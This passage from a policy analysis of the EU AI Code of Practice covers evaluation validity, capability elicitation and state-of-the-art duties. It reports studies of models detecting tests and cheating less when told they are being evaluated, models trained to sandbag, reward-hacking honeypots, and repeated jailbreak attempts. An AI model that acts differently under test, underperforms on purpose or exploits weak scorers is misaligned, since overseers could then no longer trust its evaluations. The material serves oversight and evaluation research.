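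Test results can mislead people about how a model will behave outside the test for several reasons. The test may not measure the ability it is meant to, which psychologists call a lack of construct validity. It may measure that ability well, but under conditions that differ from those in which people will use the model. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Each problem needs its own evidence. For example, making the tasks more realistic does not fix a poor definition of the ability being tested.

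There is little agreed guidance on external validity. The Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* states that the best-practice document from NAAIMES does not cover how to interpret results.

### Whether a test measures what it names

*Measuring what Matters*, the review of 445 benchmarks, mainly examined construct validity. Its 29 expert reviewers read papers from leading conferences and recorded how each benchmark defined and measured its subject. About 78% of the papers gave a definition, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and the reviewers counted as evidence even an argument that the design better captured what users want. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 31% compared their results with a more realistic setting. Reviewers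 who coded the same paper agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

One of the review's examples is a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score would not predict how a model handles large numbers, which are difficult for language models. A test of dangerous abilities can have the same flaw if its designers reuse questions written for students.

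Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and compared the scores. Two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models in roughly the same order, and their rankings should be more alike than those of benchmarks that measure different things. But the rankings from safety benchmarks that supposedly shared a subject often correlated only weakly. Accuracy on BBQ, a question set about social bias, correlated more strongly with results on reasoning tests than with results on other bias tests. Yet BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that developers report for new commercial models.

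Two benchmarks may define "bias" in different but reasonable ways, so a weak correlation between them does not prove that either is bad. Desai and colleagues also left out multi-turn tasks, so their results do not cover tests in which an agent spends hours breaking into a system. But a provider could use the same method on its own tests. If three deception tests rank its last ten models in three different orders, it should not report any single test's result as a model's tendency to deceive.

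Construct validity is probably hardest for manipulation and loss of control, because people disagree about what these terms cover. Paskov and colleagues recommended defining the risk clearly and involving experts in the field, which at least lets the supervisor see what the provider meant to measure.

### From a question set to a cyberattack

Cyber offence is easier to define, but no evaluation directly measures the risk that a model will enable large attacks. Providers have to infer that risk from other evidence, and each inference depends on an assumption.

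The easiest evidence to collect is a model's score on a set of questions about computer security. A high score shows that the model knows a lot about the subject, but not that it can use that knowledge to attack a system. A model may explain a type of software flaw perfectly yet be unable to find one in an unfamiliar program. The score can also understate a model's ability, since a model that does badly from memory may do well once it can look things up.

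Realistic tasks avoid this problem. The model gets tools and a target, and has to find or exploit a weakness. Anthropic's September 2026 system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 names four such evaluations: ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. This approach assumes that the targets and conditions resemble real ones. Test targets are often easier, because they have a known weakness, no defender is watching, and a failed attempt has no consequences. But real attackers may have months instead of hours, and can combine several models and pay for help where the models fall short. So it is unclear whether a test score overstates or understates the danger.

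The setting also includes the software around the model. The Code applies to models, not to the products built on them, but under its recitals, signatories should consider foreseeable system designs and computing resources. How to test whole systems realistically is still an open question. UK AISI points to work by Singapore's AI safety institute on building realistic environments and representative datasets for this purpose.

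A human uplift study comes closer to measuring the actual risk because it compares people who have the model with people who do not. This relies on the participants resembling real attackers in skill, motivation and available time, and on the comparison group having the tools attackers would otherwise use. Results from students are weak evidence about a state's hacking unit, which may gain much less from the model or use it much better.

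The best-known trial of how AI affects skilled computer work studied ordinary programming. METR had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks on open-source projects where they had worked for an average of five years, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. For each task, METR randomly assigned whether the developers could use early-2025 AI tools. The developers believed the tools had cut their time by 20%, according to Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

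This result is a good reason not to infer uplift from what a model can do alone, or from what its users think of it. But the trial also had limited external validity, because it covered experts working on code they knew well, with tools that soon went out of date. METR started a larger follow-up in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). For developers who had been in the first trial, tasks now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For new recruits, tasks took 4% less time with AI (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

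METR considers even these figures unreliable, because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI, and one participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. The study therefore missed the people and tasks that would have shown the largest gains. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse. A provider running a cyber uplift study could face the same problem, because the security experts who gain most from AI may be the least willing to join a group that works without it.

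Asking people about their gains is easier but less reliable. Respondents to a May 2026 survey estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work (METR, 2026). This does not contradict the trials, which measured speed rather than value. But METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and actual gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

Even a perfect uplift study would not measure harm, which also depends on how many people want to attack, whether they would use this model, and how quickly defenders respond, perhaps with the help of the same model. Signatories address these factors through risk modelling and risk estimation, under Measures 3.3 and 3.4. Both must use state-of-the-art methods, but the validity standards in Appendix 3 apply only to model evaluations, so they do not cover this step, which has the least evidence behind it.

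A provider that is 80% sure of each of the three inferences (from questions to tasks, from tasks to uplift and from uplift to harm) can be only about 51% sure of all three, if the inferences are independent. An uplift study leaves only the last inference, from uplift to harm, but such studies are slow and expensive and cover fewer situations.

The chain also assumes a human attacker, but OpenAI's agents acted without one in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. An uplift study could find no benefit to human hackers and still miss the risk of agents attacking on their own.

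### Models that recognise tests

All of these inferences become doubtful if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The Code lists evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, among the capabilities that can be a source of systemic risk. Its definition of deception also covers cases where a model detects an evaluation and underperforms. The glossary entry on external validity does not mention evaluation awareness.

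In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They showed each model 413 transcripts from 13 benchmarks and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether the conversation was part of an evaluation. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest models tested (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) scored highest, so today's best models can probably do better.

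How often a model classes a transcript as a test depends heavily on the wording of the question. For Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, Opus 4.6 classed at least 95% of transcripts as tests when asked about their authenticity, but only 60% when asked where they came from. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly, so they treat their results as an upper limit on what a model would notice by itself. This limit holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

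A transcript that does not mention a test is weak evidence that the model failed to detect one, because models do not always write down what they detect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier, trained on the models' internal activity, could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, though this may partly reflect superficial differences between the prompts.

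External validity depends on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested this by putting Anthropic's models in a honeypot, an environment with a planted opportunity to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but its predecessor Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

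Across a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scorer, and peralice has the impression that it exploits weak scorers about as often as Opus 5.5 does. If that is right, part of the apparent large improvement in honesty comes from recognising honeypots. Few real tests are as easy to recognise as these. The work took a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative.

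Recognizing a test does not always make a model look safer. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, studied the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open model. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it treated a request as a test of its abilities than when it thought the user was testing its boundaries. Ten of the eleven opening lines that the researchers inserted into its reasoning shifted compliance in the predicted direction. These results come from one fairly small model, but they suggest that a provider can't correct for awareness by adding a fixed amount to its risk estimate, because awareness could make a model look more dangerous in one test and less dangerous in another.

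In October 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of tests that gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a chance to commit blackmail and other crimes. According to the system card passage quoted by Willison (2025), the model had often remarked that it was in a test, and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* recounts that an outside evaluator later declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model for much the same reason. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models.

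The most useful evidence comes from suppressing a model's awareness of being tested and seeing what changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 by inhibiting the internal representations linked to that awareness. According to a summary by hugobowne in *Evaluation Awareness*, the model then cooperated more with misuse, but its deception and power-seeking changed little. Its rates of misaligned behaviour stayed below those of two earlier Claude models without the intervention. Awareness had therefore made the model look only somewhat safer than it was.

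Anthropic's pipeline linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. This criticism is fair, because the 43% figure gives readers a reason to be cautious about the test results but no way to correct them.

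### When evaluations go out of date

Evaluations can also lose external validity over time. Under Measure 7.6, signatories must update the Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting the model's risks. One of the Code's examples is a development that materially undermines the evaluations' external validity. Others are serious incidents, better evaluation methods, and material changes in how people use the model.

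An update requires a new round of the full risk assessment. Under the Code, the provider should complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem, and must give the AI Office the new report within five business days of approving it internally. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the provider must complete the update before releasing that change.

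Providers do not have to make the regular six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have stayed the same. But an unchanged model's evaluations can still become outdated, for instance because researchers discover that the model can tell when it is being evaluated. In that case, only the duty to respond to new developments applies, and the provider is the first to decide whether the grounds are good enough.

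The Fable 5.2 result is a good example because it appeared two days after the model's release. A quick experiment in one environment probably doesn't undermine a whole safety case, but it gives Anthropic a reason to add the same line to its own tests. If the results changed as much on tests that its safety case relies on, Anthropic would find it hard to justify leaving the report unchanged.

In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The card's summary does not link the change to Measure 7.6, but the measure calls for this kind of reassessment.

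Measure 7.2 makes the duty easier to enforce, because signatories must state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their case would no longer hold. For example, a provider could commit to a reassessment if telling the model about a test changes its rate of misbehaviour by more than 10 percentage points. A condition such as "new evidence about the validity of our tests" would be too vague to be useful.

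### Whether anyone can show this for catastrophes

One objection is that nobody can yet demonstrate external validity for rare catastrophic risks. Testers cannot let volunteers attack a real power grid to compare results with and without a model. Repeating tests does not help much either. To be 95% confident that a model does something less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about three million runs in which it never happens, and the result applies only to uses that resemble those runs. On this view, the Code requires something impossible, and providers will respond with paperwork.

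The Code calls for evaluations that are "suitably calibrated" but does not require proof that their results hold outside the test. It accepts that the way to show calibration will vary by risk, and it requires a safety margin for the remaining uncertainty. Its recitals also invoke the precautionary principle where the scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment. A provider can therefore comply with an honest estimate and a wide enough margin.

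This seems like the right reading of the text, but calibration normally means comparing predictions with outcomes. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, so a provider can choose almost any margin and call it sufficient.

Providers could, however, build a record of predictive accuracy for the earlier steps. A provider can use task scores to predict the outcome of an uplift study, or use its tests to predict how often a certain kind of misbehaviour will occur in the first three months of real use. If it expected one case in 1,000 uses and found one in 200, its prediction was too low by a factor of five, and it should allow for that next time. The Code supports this approach by requiring the margin to take into account, among other things, the historical accuracy of similar assessments. Comparing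 predictions with outcomes would make external validity a testable standard for common, observable behaviour. For the final step to catastrophe, the provider can only state its assumptions and explain why the margin is wide enough.

### What a supervisor could check

The AI Office could begin by asking what each evaluation is evidence for. OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports state the claim the test was designed to examine and the evidence that the result is valid. It distinguishes claims about whether a model can do something, how well a safeguard holds up, and how models compare under equal conditions. A test that is fine for comparing two models may be poor evidence about how much either would help a real attacker.

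The provider should be able to list the main differences between the test and real use, with the likely direction and size of each one's effect on the results. Model Reports must already explain the uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and integrate it into AI systems. Where the provider claims that a difference doesn't matter, the AI Office can ask for a rerun with that difference removed, for example by adding an active defender to a hacking task.

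Evaluation awareness is fairly easy to check. The EvalDetectBench software works with any test built for Inspect, a widely used evaluation framework, and needs only ordinary access to the model. The AI Office would also need transcripts of real use, preferably from the same family of models, because Li and colleagues found that the model that wrote the transcripts accounted for 11% of the variation in ratings. A high score would show that the model can recognise the test, but not that this changes its behaviour. To check whether it does, the AI Office could run the test with and without a line announcing it, or ask the provider to suppress the awareness inside the model and report how its behaviour changes.

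It can also request a larger random sample of transcripts and look for remarks by the model about being tested. Many such remarks would be a reason to distrust the results, but their absence would prove little, since some models almost never write them down.

After release, the AI Office can compare the provider's predictions with incident reports and the results of its monitoring. It can also check whether any of the conditions the provider listed under Measure 7.2 has occurred. Both checks work much better if the provider wrote down specific numbers before release.

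## Capability elicitation and the risk of underestimating a model

A model's test score depends partly on how hard the testers try to get it to perform well. A model that fails a hacking task in one short attempt may solve it when given a command line, more time and a second try. Elicitation is the technical work of bringing out such abilities. Under-elicitation, or bringing out less than the model can do, makes a dangerous model look safer than it is.

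Appendix 3.2 of the Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires testers to use at least state-of-the-art methods to elicit a model's propensities as well as its capabilities. They have to bring out what the model can likely do, not everything it could do in principle. They must also guard against deception by the model, including sandbagging, where it underperforms on purpose.

The appendix also sets two minimum levels of effort. Testers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors (people who might use the model to cause harm) in the provider's own risk scenarios. They must also match the expected context of use, such as the tools and software around the model. That context includes products the provider plans or is considering, and known uses of similar models unless the provider can rule out similar use of its own model.

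A provider can meet one of these minimums and miss the other. For example, a provider that sells a coding agent might test exactly that product, with all its refusals in place. This test matches normal use but not misuse by an attacker, who would try to get around the refusals. If the provider instead tests an unrestricted model in a plain chat window, refusals no longer hide what the model can do, but the test misses what the agent's tools add.

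### What each technique does to a score

Test-time compute, the first technique the appendix names, is the computing power a model uses while it works on a task. Evaluators usually count it in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. A larger token budget lets the model work longer, correct mistakes or start again. Rate limits cap how many requests a user can send in a given time, so a low limit restricts the number of attempts and can make a task time out while the model waits.

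Scaffolding is the software that runs a model as an agent. It feeds each action's result back to the model, and may summarise earlier steps when the record gets too long for the model to read at once. Tools such as a command line let the model carry out a plan rather than only describe it, and check its answer by running code. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, can teach the model to use these tools properly or stop it from refusing. Better prompts can achieve some of this with less effort, for instance by telling the model to split up the task and check its work.

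Much of the effort in capability elicitation only removes accidental obstacles. METR (2024) calls a failure "spurious" if it has little to do with the model's underlying ability and is easy to fix. Its examples include software that cuts off part of the instructions, an ethical refusal, and an agent that submits its answer without checking it, despite having plenty of tokens left. Under Appendix 3.4, test teams must have enough engineering support to find and fix bugs and refusals that artificially lower the results.

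Letting a model work longer on a task does not always raise its score. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) found that on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, models often reached a good answer and then made it worse by continuing to revise it. A provider should therefore try several settings on its practice tasks and use the one that works best.

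### Repeated attempts and the choice of attacker

If a model solves a task in 5% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^k. This chance is 40% with 10 attempts and 92% with 50.

The relevant figure depends on the misuse actor. An actor whose first failure would alert the target has a 5% chance of success. A criminal group that can practise on its own copy of the target's software can make 50 attempts and use the one that works, so its chance is 92%. Cost is unlikely to stop the group. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives an average cost of about $10 per run with a limit of 50 million tokens, so 50 runs would cost about $500.

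The actor also has to recognise when the model has given a correct answer. A hacker knows at once whether an exploit works, but someone with 50 sets of instructions for making a pathogen may not know which one is right until they try them in a laboratory. An expert might pick out the right one when a novice would not. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* therefore distinguishes actors by their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their access to computing power.

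The 92% figure applies to a single task with independent attempts. An average score of 5% across 100 tasks could also mean that the model always solves five of them and never solves the rest, in which case repeated attempts add nothing. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator needs to run each task several times and calculate a success rate for each task.

A tester who makes too few attempts can miss the risk completely. With 10 attempts at a task the model completes 5% of the time, the tester has a 60% chance of seeing no successes and might report that the model can't do it. Even 50 failures in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of nearly 6%.

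The Code leaves the provider to describe the actor. It quantifies the resources of only one kind of attacker, a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million. That definition is for protecting a model against theft and has no formal role in elicitation, but it indicates the resources an attacker could have. At AISI's average cost, 1% of the €1 million would pay for about 1,000 runs, enough for a 63% chance of solving a task that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts on average.

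### How much elicitation changes results

McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks, using the same simple scaffold for all of them. Each model attempted each task five times with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five times without it. They then compared scores at the usual published token budgets with scores at much larger ones.

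| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

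The two large gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 tasks. The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro were small partly because the usual budgets are already generous. Performance on those two benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens, according to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*. On HealthBench, though, a budget 600 times larger made almost no difference.

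Letting a model submit more than one answer raised scores on all five benchmarks, by 6 to 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and 9 points without this feedback. Such feedback is realistic in hacking, where an exploit either works or fails, but less realistic for open-ended expert questions.

Many short runs are not always a good substitute for one long run. At the same total budget, splitting the tokens among ten attempts raised the chance of at least one success on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, splitting added only 3 percentage points on average, and three of the newer models did worse than with a single long run.

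Token budgets seem to matter especially for cyber offence. On 71 tasks in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. In the March 2026 experiments, models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The budget also affects estimates of the time horizon, which UK AISI measures here at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. At the frontier, the time horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

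UK AISI found that tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer models also gain more from large budgets. A provider that keeps the same budget from one model to the next may therefore understate the gain in capability. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in cyber time horizons is about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

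The evidence on scaffolding is mixed. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on a set of programming tasks with light elicitation and 62.2% with strong elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR's earlier finding that elicitation changed results on certain agentic tasks much more than switching model versions did.

But METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no clear benefit from the specialised agent software, or scaffolds, that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their models. When METR resampled its results, Claude Code beat METR's own simple loop in 50.7% of the samples for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat METR's scaffold for GPT-5 in only 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget to 32 million barely changed the time horizon.

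These findings are compatible, since replacing a poor scaffold with a decent one can help a lot even if switching between two decent ones may not. METR also tested mainly software tasks, and UK AISI acknowledges that gains from large budgets may not extend to all software tasks. A provider could check its own scaffold with little effort by running a sample of its tasks with a good public alternative.

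Propensities are harder to elicit than capabilities because there is no best performance to aim for. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a preregistered study, tested six models in four set-ups on four safety benchmarks. A scaffold that split each task among several model calls and merged their answers lowered measured safety by 7.3 points on average, while the other two scaffolds had little effect. The same scaffold made an Opus model more sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear) by 16.8 points, but made Llama 4 less so by 18.8 points. Switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions changed measured safety by 5 to 20 points. Testers therefore can't assume that one set-up will bring out every model's worst behaviour. It is probably best to test propensities in several realistic set-ups and report the full range of results.

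### What developers said they did

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, compared the stated practices of eight developers with Appendix 3.2. It found relevant practices for three of them.

| Developer and model | Attempts and compute | Scaffolding and tools | Prompts | Helpful-only versions (few or no safeguards) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
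| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flexible token limits in cyber tests; five attempts in a virology test | Cyber and weapons tests | Revised after study of failures in weapons tests | Weapons tests |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Twelve attempts in cyber tests | Tools in cyber tests; scaffolding "where relevant" | "Where relevant" | "Where relevant" |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests; 50 in tests of deceptive behaviour | Cyber, AI research and deception tests | Weapons and cyber tests | None listed |

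Every entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba was "Not Mentioned". The entries describe only their public documents, so the companies may have done more in private. Of the five, only xAI has signed the safety chapter.

The table also shows that results are hard to compare across companies. If a model solves a task in 5% of attempts, its chance of at least one success is 23% with Anthropic's five attempts, 46% with OpenAI's twelve and 92% with Google DeepMind's maximum of 50. OpenAI's system card did not specify which "where relevant" techniques each evaluation used, so readers could not tell how strong any particular result was.

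Disclosure has since improved somewhat. Meta and xAI were among five companies that had published and updated fuller safety frameworks by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). But none of the nine companies it graded received better than a C+ for risk assessment, and four received an F, although those grades cover much more than elicitation.

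### When testers can stop

A model that succeeds at a task without cheating or having memorised the answer can do the task, but a failure shows only that the testers' methods did not work, and another team may later find a better prompt. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), therefore treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. Since testers can't try everything, they need a rule for when they have done enough.

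METR's 2024 guidelines include a rule for when testers can stop trying to fix a model's failures. Testers start with practice tasks, find the main causes of failure and try to fix them. They stop once they have fixed every spurious failure and dealt with all the other major types. If new types keep appearing, they may stop after dealing with the top five causes. They then run the final tasks, again correct any spurious failures, and count the remaining failures as real.

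The testers also record why each final run failed, so that an outsider can check their explanations against the transcripts. They state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR called these recommendations informed guesses because it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way. The recommendations are old for this field, but a supervisor could still check whether a provider had followed them.

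UK AISI is working to define "minimum informative budgets" for computing power by checking whether a model stops reaching new tasks as its token budget grows. McFadyen and colleagues use a similar test, counting growth as weak if the score rises by less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. But a curve can also flatten because the scaffold handles long tasks badly or limits the number of steps, so a plateau is weak evidence of what a better set-up would achieve.

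Another proposal, from UK AISI and Irregular, which also tests models' cyber abilities, is to set the budget where cost per success is lowest. Cost per success is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high at small budgets because few attempts succeed, then falls, and rises again when most of the extra money goes on hopeless attempts. The budget at the lowest point seems reasonable for a criminal looking for cheap victims, but it is probably too low for a state that wants to break into one particular system and will keep paying past that point.

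METR also recommends trying the whole procedure on an older, well-understood model. If that model does much worse than expected, the procedure is probably at fault. The most direct way to check that no easy improvement remains is to have a second team try to beat the first team's score.

### The safety margin

Some uncertainty will remain whatever rule the testers use. The safety margin in Measure 4.1 has to allow for under-elicitation, but the measure does not specify how large the margin should be.

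A provider could base the size of its safety margin on how much outside teams raised its previous model's score after release. Suppose the provider's higher risk tier begins at 50% on a set of cyber tasks, and its new model scores 35%. If outside teams raised the previous model's score by 12 points, the provider should plan for about 47% this time, which leaves only 3 points for other sources of uncertainty. It could then test the model more thoroughly or treat it as already in the higher tier.

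Past gains are a good guide only if the earlier testing was about as thorough. A provider that stopped while the score was still climbing needs a wider margin. UK AISI's estimate of the time horizon grew about sevenfold when only the token budget increased, so a margin of 20 or 30% could be far too small for a test run at 2.5 million tokens. The structured protocol also cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

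The margin also has to cover changes after the test. If the price of tokens falls by 80%, an attacker who could afford 10 attempts can afford 50, and the chance of at least one success in the 5% example rises from 40% to 92%, although the model is the same. Measure 7.6 lists added tools and more test-time compute as examples of changes that may require a new Model Report. It does not mention cheaper tokens, but a provider could include a price threshold among the conditions that would invalidate its safety case.

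### Sandbagging

The methods described so far mostly assume that the model is trying to do well. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained some models to hide abilities during tests, and a second team tried to identify them but could not reliably tell them from normal models.

Further training on correct answers restored the full performance of the models that were hiding abilities. It sometimes improved the normal models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less for a risk assessment, because the provider mainly needs to know what the model can do. Appendix 3.2 requires the provider to minimise the risk of deception, and it can do so by using further training to bring out an ability, without establishing whether the model was hiding it.

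Taylor and colleagues warn that the models in their study may have been easier to restore to full performance than models that underperform for reasons of their own. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* adds that a model might do better with strategies no human would use than by imitating human demonstrations, or might need more examples than testers can supply. A low score after fine-tuning is stronger evidence of limited capability than a low score after prompting alone, but for these reasons it still does not set an upper limit on what the model can do. Underestimation also overlaps with evaluation awareness, since a model that recognises a test can deliberately underperform only there.

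### Testing the safeguards with the same effort

Appendix 3.3 also requires providers to attack their own safeguards. Measure 7.3 then requires the Model Report to compare the risk from the fully elicited model with the risk once the safeguards are in place.

This comparison is fair only if the testers work as hard as a determined attacker would on both versions of the model. Suppose the fully elicited version completes 60% of the tasks in a weapons test and the safeguarded version completes 2%. If the testers gave the first version tools and 50 attempts but asked the second a single plain question, some of the 58-point difference comes from the weaker effort rather than the safeguards.

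Repeated attempts also make a jailbreak more likely to succeed. One that works 1% of the time has a 39% chance of working at least once in 50 attempts, and an 87% chance in 200. Rate limits and account bans can reduce the number of attempts, but a provider that relies on them should test whether attackers can get around them by opening new accounts. If the provider publishes the model's weights, attackers can run the model without these limits and retrain it. In that case, the result for the fully elicited model is probably the better guide to the risk.

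### What a supervisor could check

For each risk scenario, the AI Office could ask who the misuse actor is, what they can spend, how many attempts they can make and whether they would recognise a success. It can then compare the answers with the test settings. A provider that describes a well-funded criminal group but gives the model one attempt with 2 million tokens has not met the minimum in Appendix 3.2.

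Model Reports must describe how the provider elicited the model's capabilities and how the scores compare across evaluation settings. This information would be most useful as a curve of the score against the token budget, with the success rate on every task. The AI Office could see from the curve whether the score was still rising when the test ended. It could also use the success rates to recalculate the risk from an actor with more attempts than the provider assumed.

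It could also read a random sample of failed runs and sort them into refusals, software faults, exhausted budgets and real failures. If a quarter of the failures are refusals, the score is too low and the provider should run those tasks again. Under Measure 10.1 the AI Office can ask why the provider chose a particular method, which would be a good way to learn which techniques the provider tried and rejected.

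Academic papers are a poor cross-check. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites an audit by Gringras and Salahshoor of 4,766 papers, which found that the typical paper reported results well behind what frontier models could do at the time of the evaluation. A better test is to give a second team the same model and tasks for two weeks. If the team raises the score from 20% to 45%, the original elicitation was inadequate, regardless of the method reported. If it gains only 2 points, the provider's result is much more credible. To guard against sandbagging, the team would also need permission to fine-tune the model.

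## The duty to use state-of-the-art methods

A second team may get a higher score than a provider just because it uses a newer method. The Code addresses this by requiring signatories to use state-of-the-art methods. It doesn't name the exact methods, so each provider must decide how advanced its tests need to be and may later have to defend that decision to the AI Office.

### Three terms in the glossary

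Samwald and colleagues define "best practice" as the way of assessing and reducing systemic risks that providers of models with those risks accept as best at a given time. The "state of the art" is the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, and it goes beyond best practice. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for the purpose of the risk assessment or mitigation. A provider can meet the "appropriate" standard with best practice, the state of the art or something newer still.

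Best practice depends on what a few companies accept. In their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. If those companies all settled for a weak test, it would count as best practice. The state of the art is a safer standard because it also includes research done elsewhere.

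Read literally, though, the definitions lead to an absurd result. If every provider adopted the best evaluation method in existence, that method would become best practice, and they would no longer be using the state of the art. The sensible reading is that a provider complies if no better method is available. Recital (i), in which signatories agree to interpret the measures according to their purpose, supports this reading. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of a different commitment, also considers both the text's purpose and its ordinary meaning.

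### Where the Code requires the state of the art

The standard varies from one provision to another:

| Provision | What it covers | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 3.2, first paragraph | Model evaluations as a whole | At least state of the art |
| Measure 3.2, second paragraph | Fit between the method, the model and the risk | Appropriate |
| Appendix 3.2 | Level and techniques of elicitation | At least state of the art |
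| Appendix 3.3 | Techniques for testing safety mitigations | At least state of the art |
| Appendix 3.4 | Testers' access, time and resources | Adequate or appropriate |
| Measure 5.1 | The safety mitigations themselves | Appropriate |

The two paragraphs of Measure 3.2 apply together. A new benchmark that is the best of its kind meets the first paragraph, but it doesn't meet the second if it is the wrong test for the risk being assessed. An older test that fits the risk well meets the second paragraph but not the first.

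The Code sets a lower standard for safeguards than for the tests of those safeguards. A provider may use the same kind of filter as all its competitors if the filter is robust enough, but the provider must test it using attack techniques that are at least state-of-the-art.

In Recital (a), Signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" by less advanced means. Measure 3.2 has no such exception, so a provider that relies on the recital is interpreting the measure in light of its purpose.

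"Conclusively" sets a high standard. A low score on an old test does not meet it, because the main worry about old tests is that they miss abilities. Evidence that the model lacks something the harm depends on would be more convincing. For example, a model that cannot write a short working program, even after fine-tuning to do so, will not carry out a sophisticated cyberattack by itself.

Few frontier models are that weak. The exception is probably most useful for models that cross the Act's computing threshold but are not among the most advanced. The chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years.

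### When a stronger method appears before release

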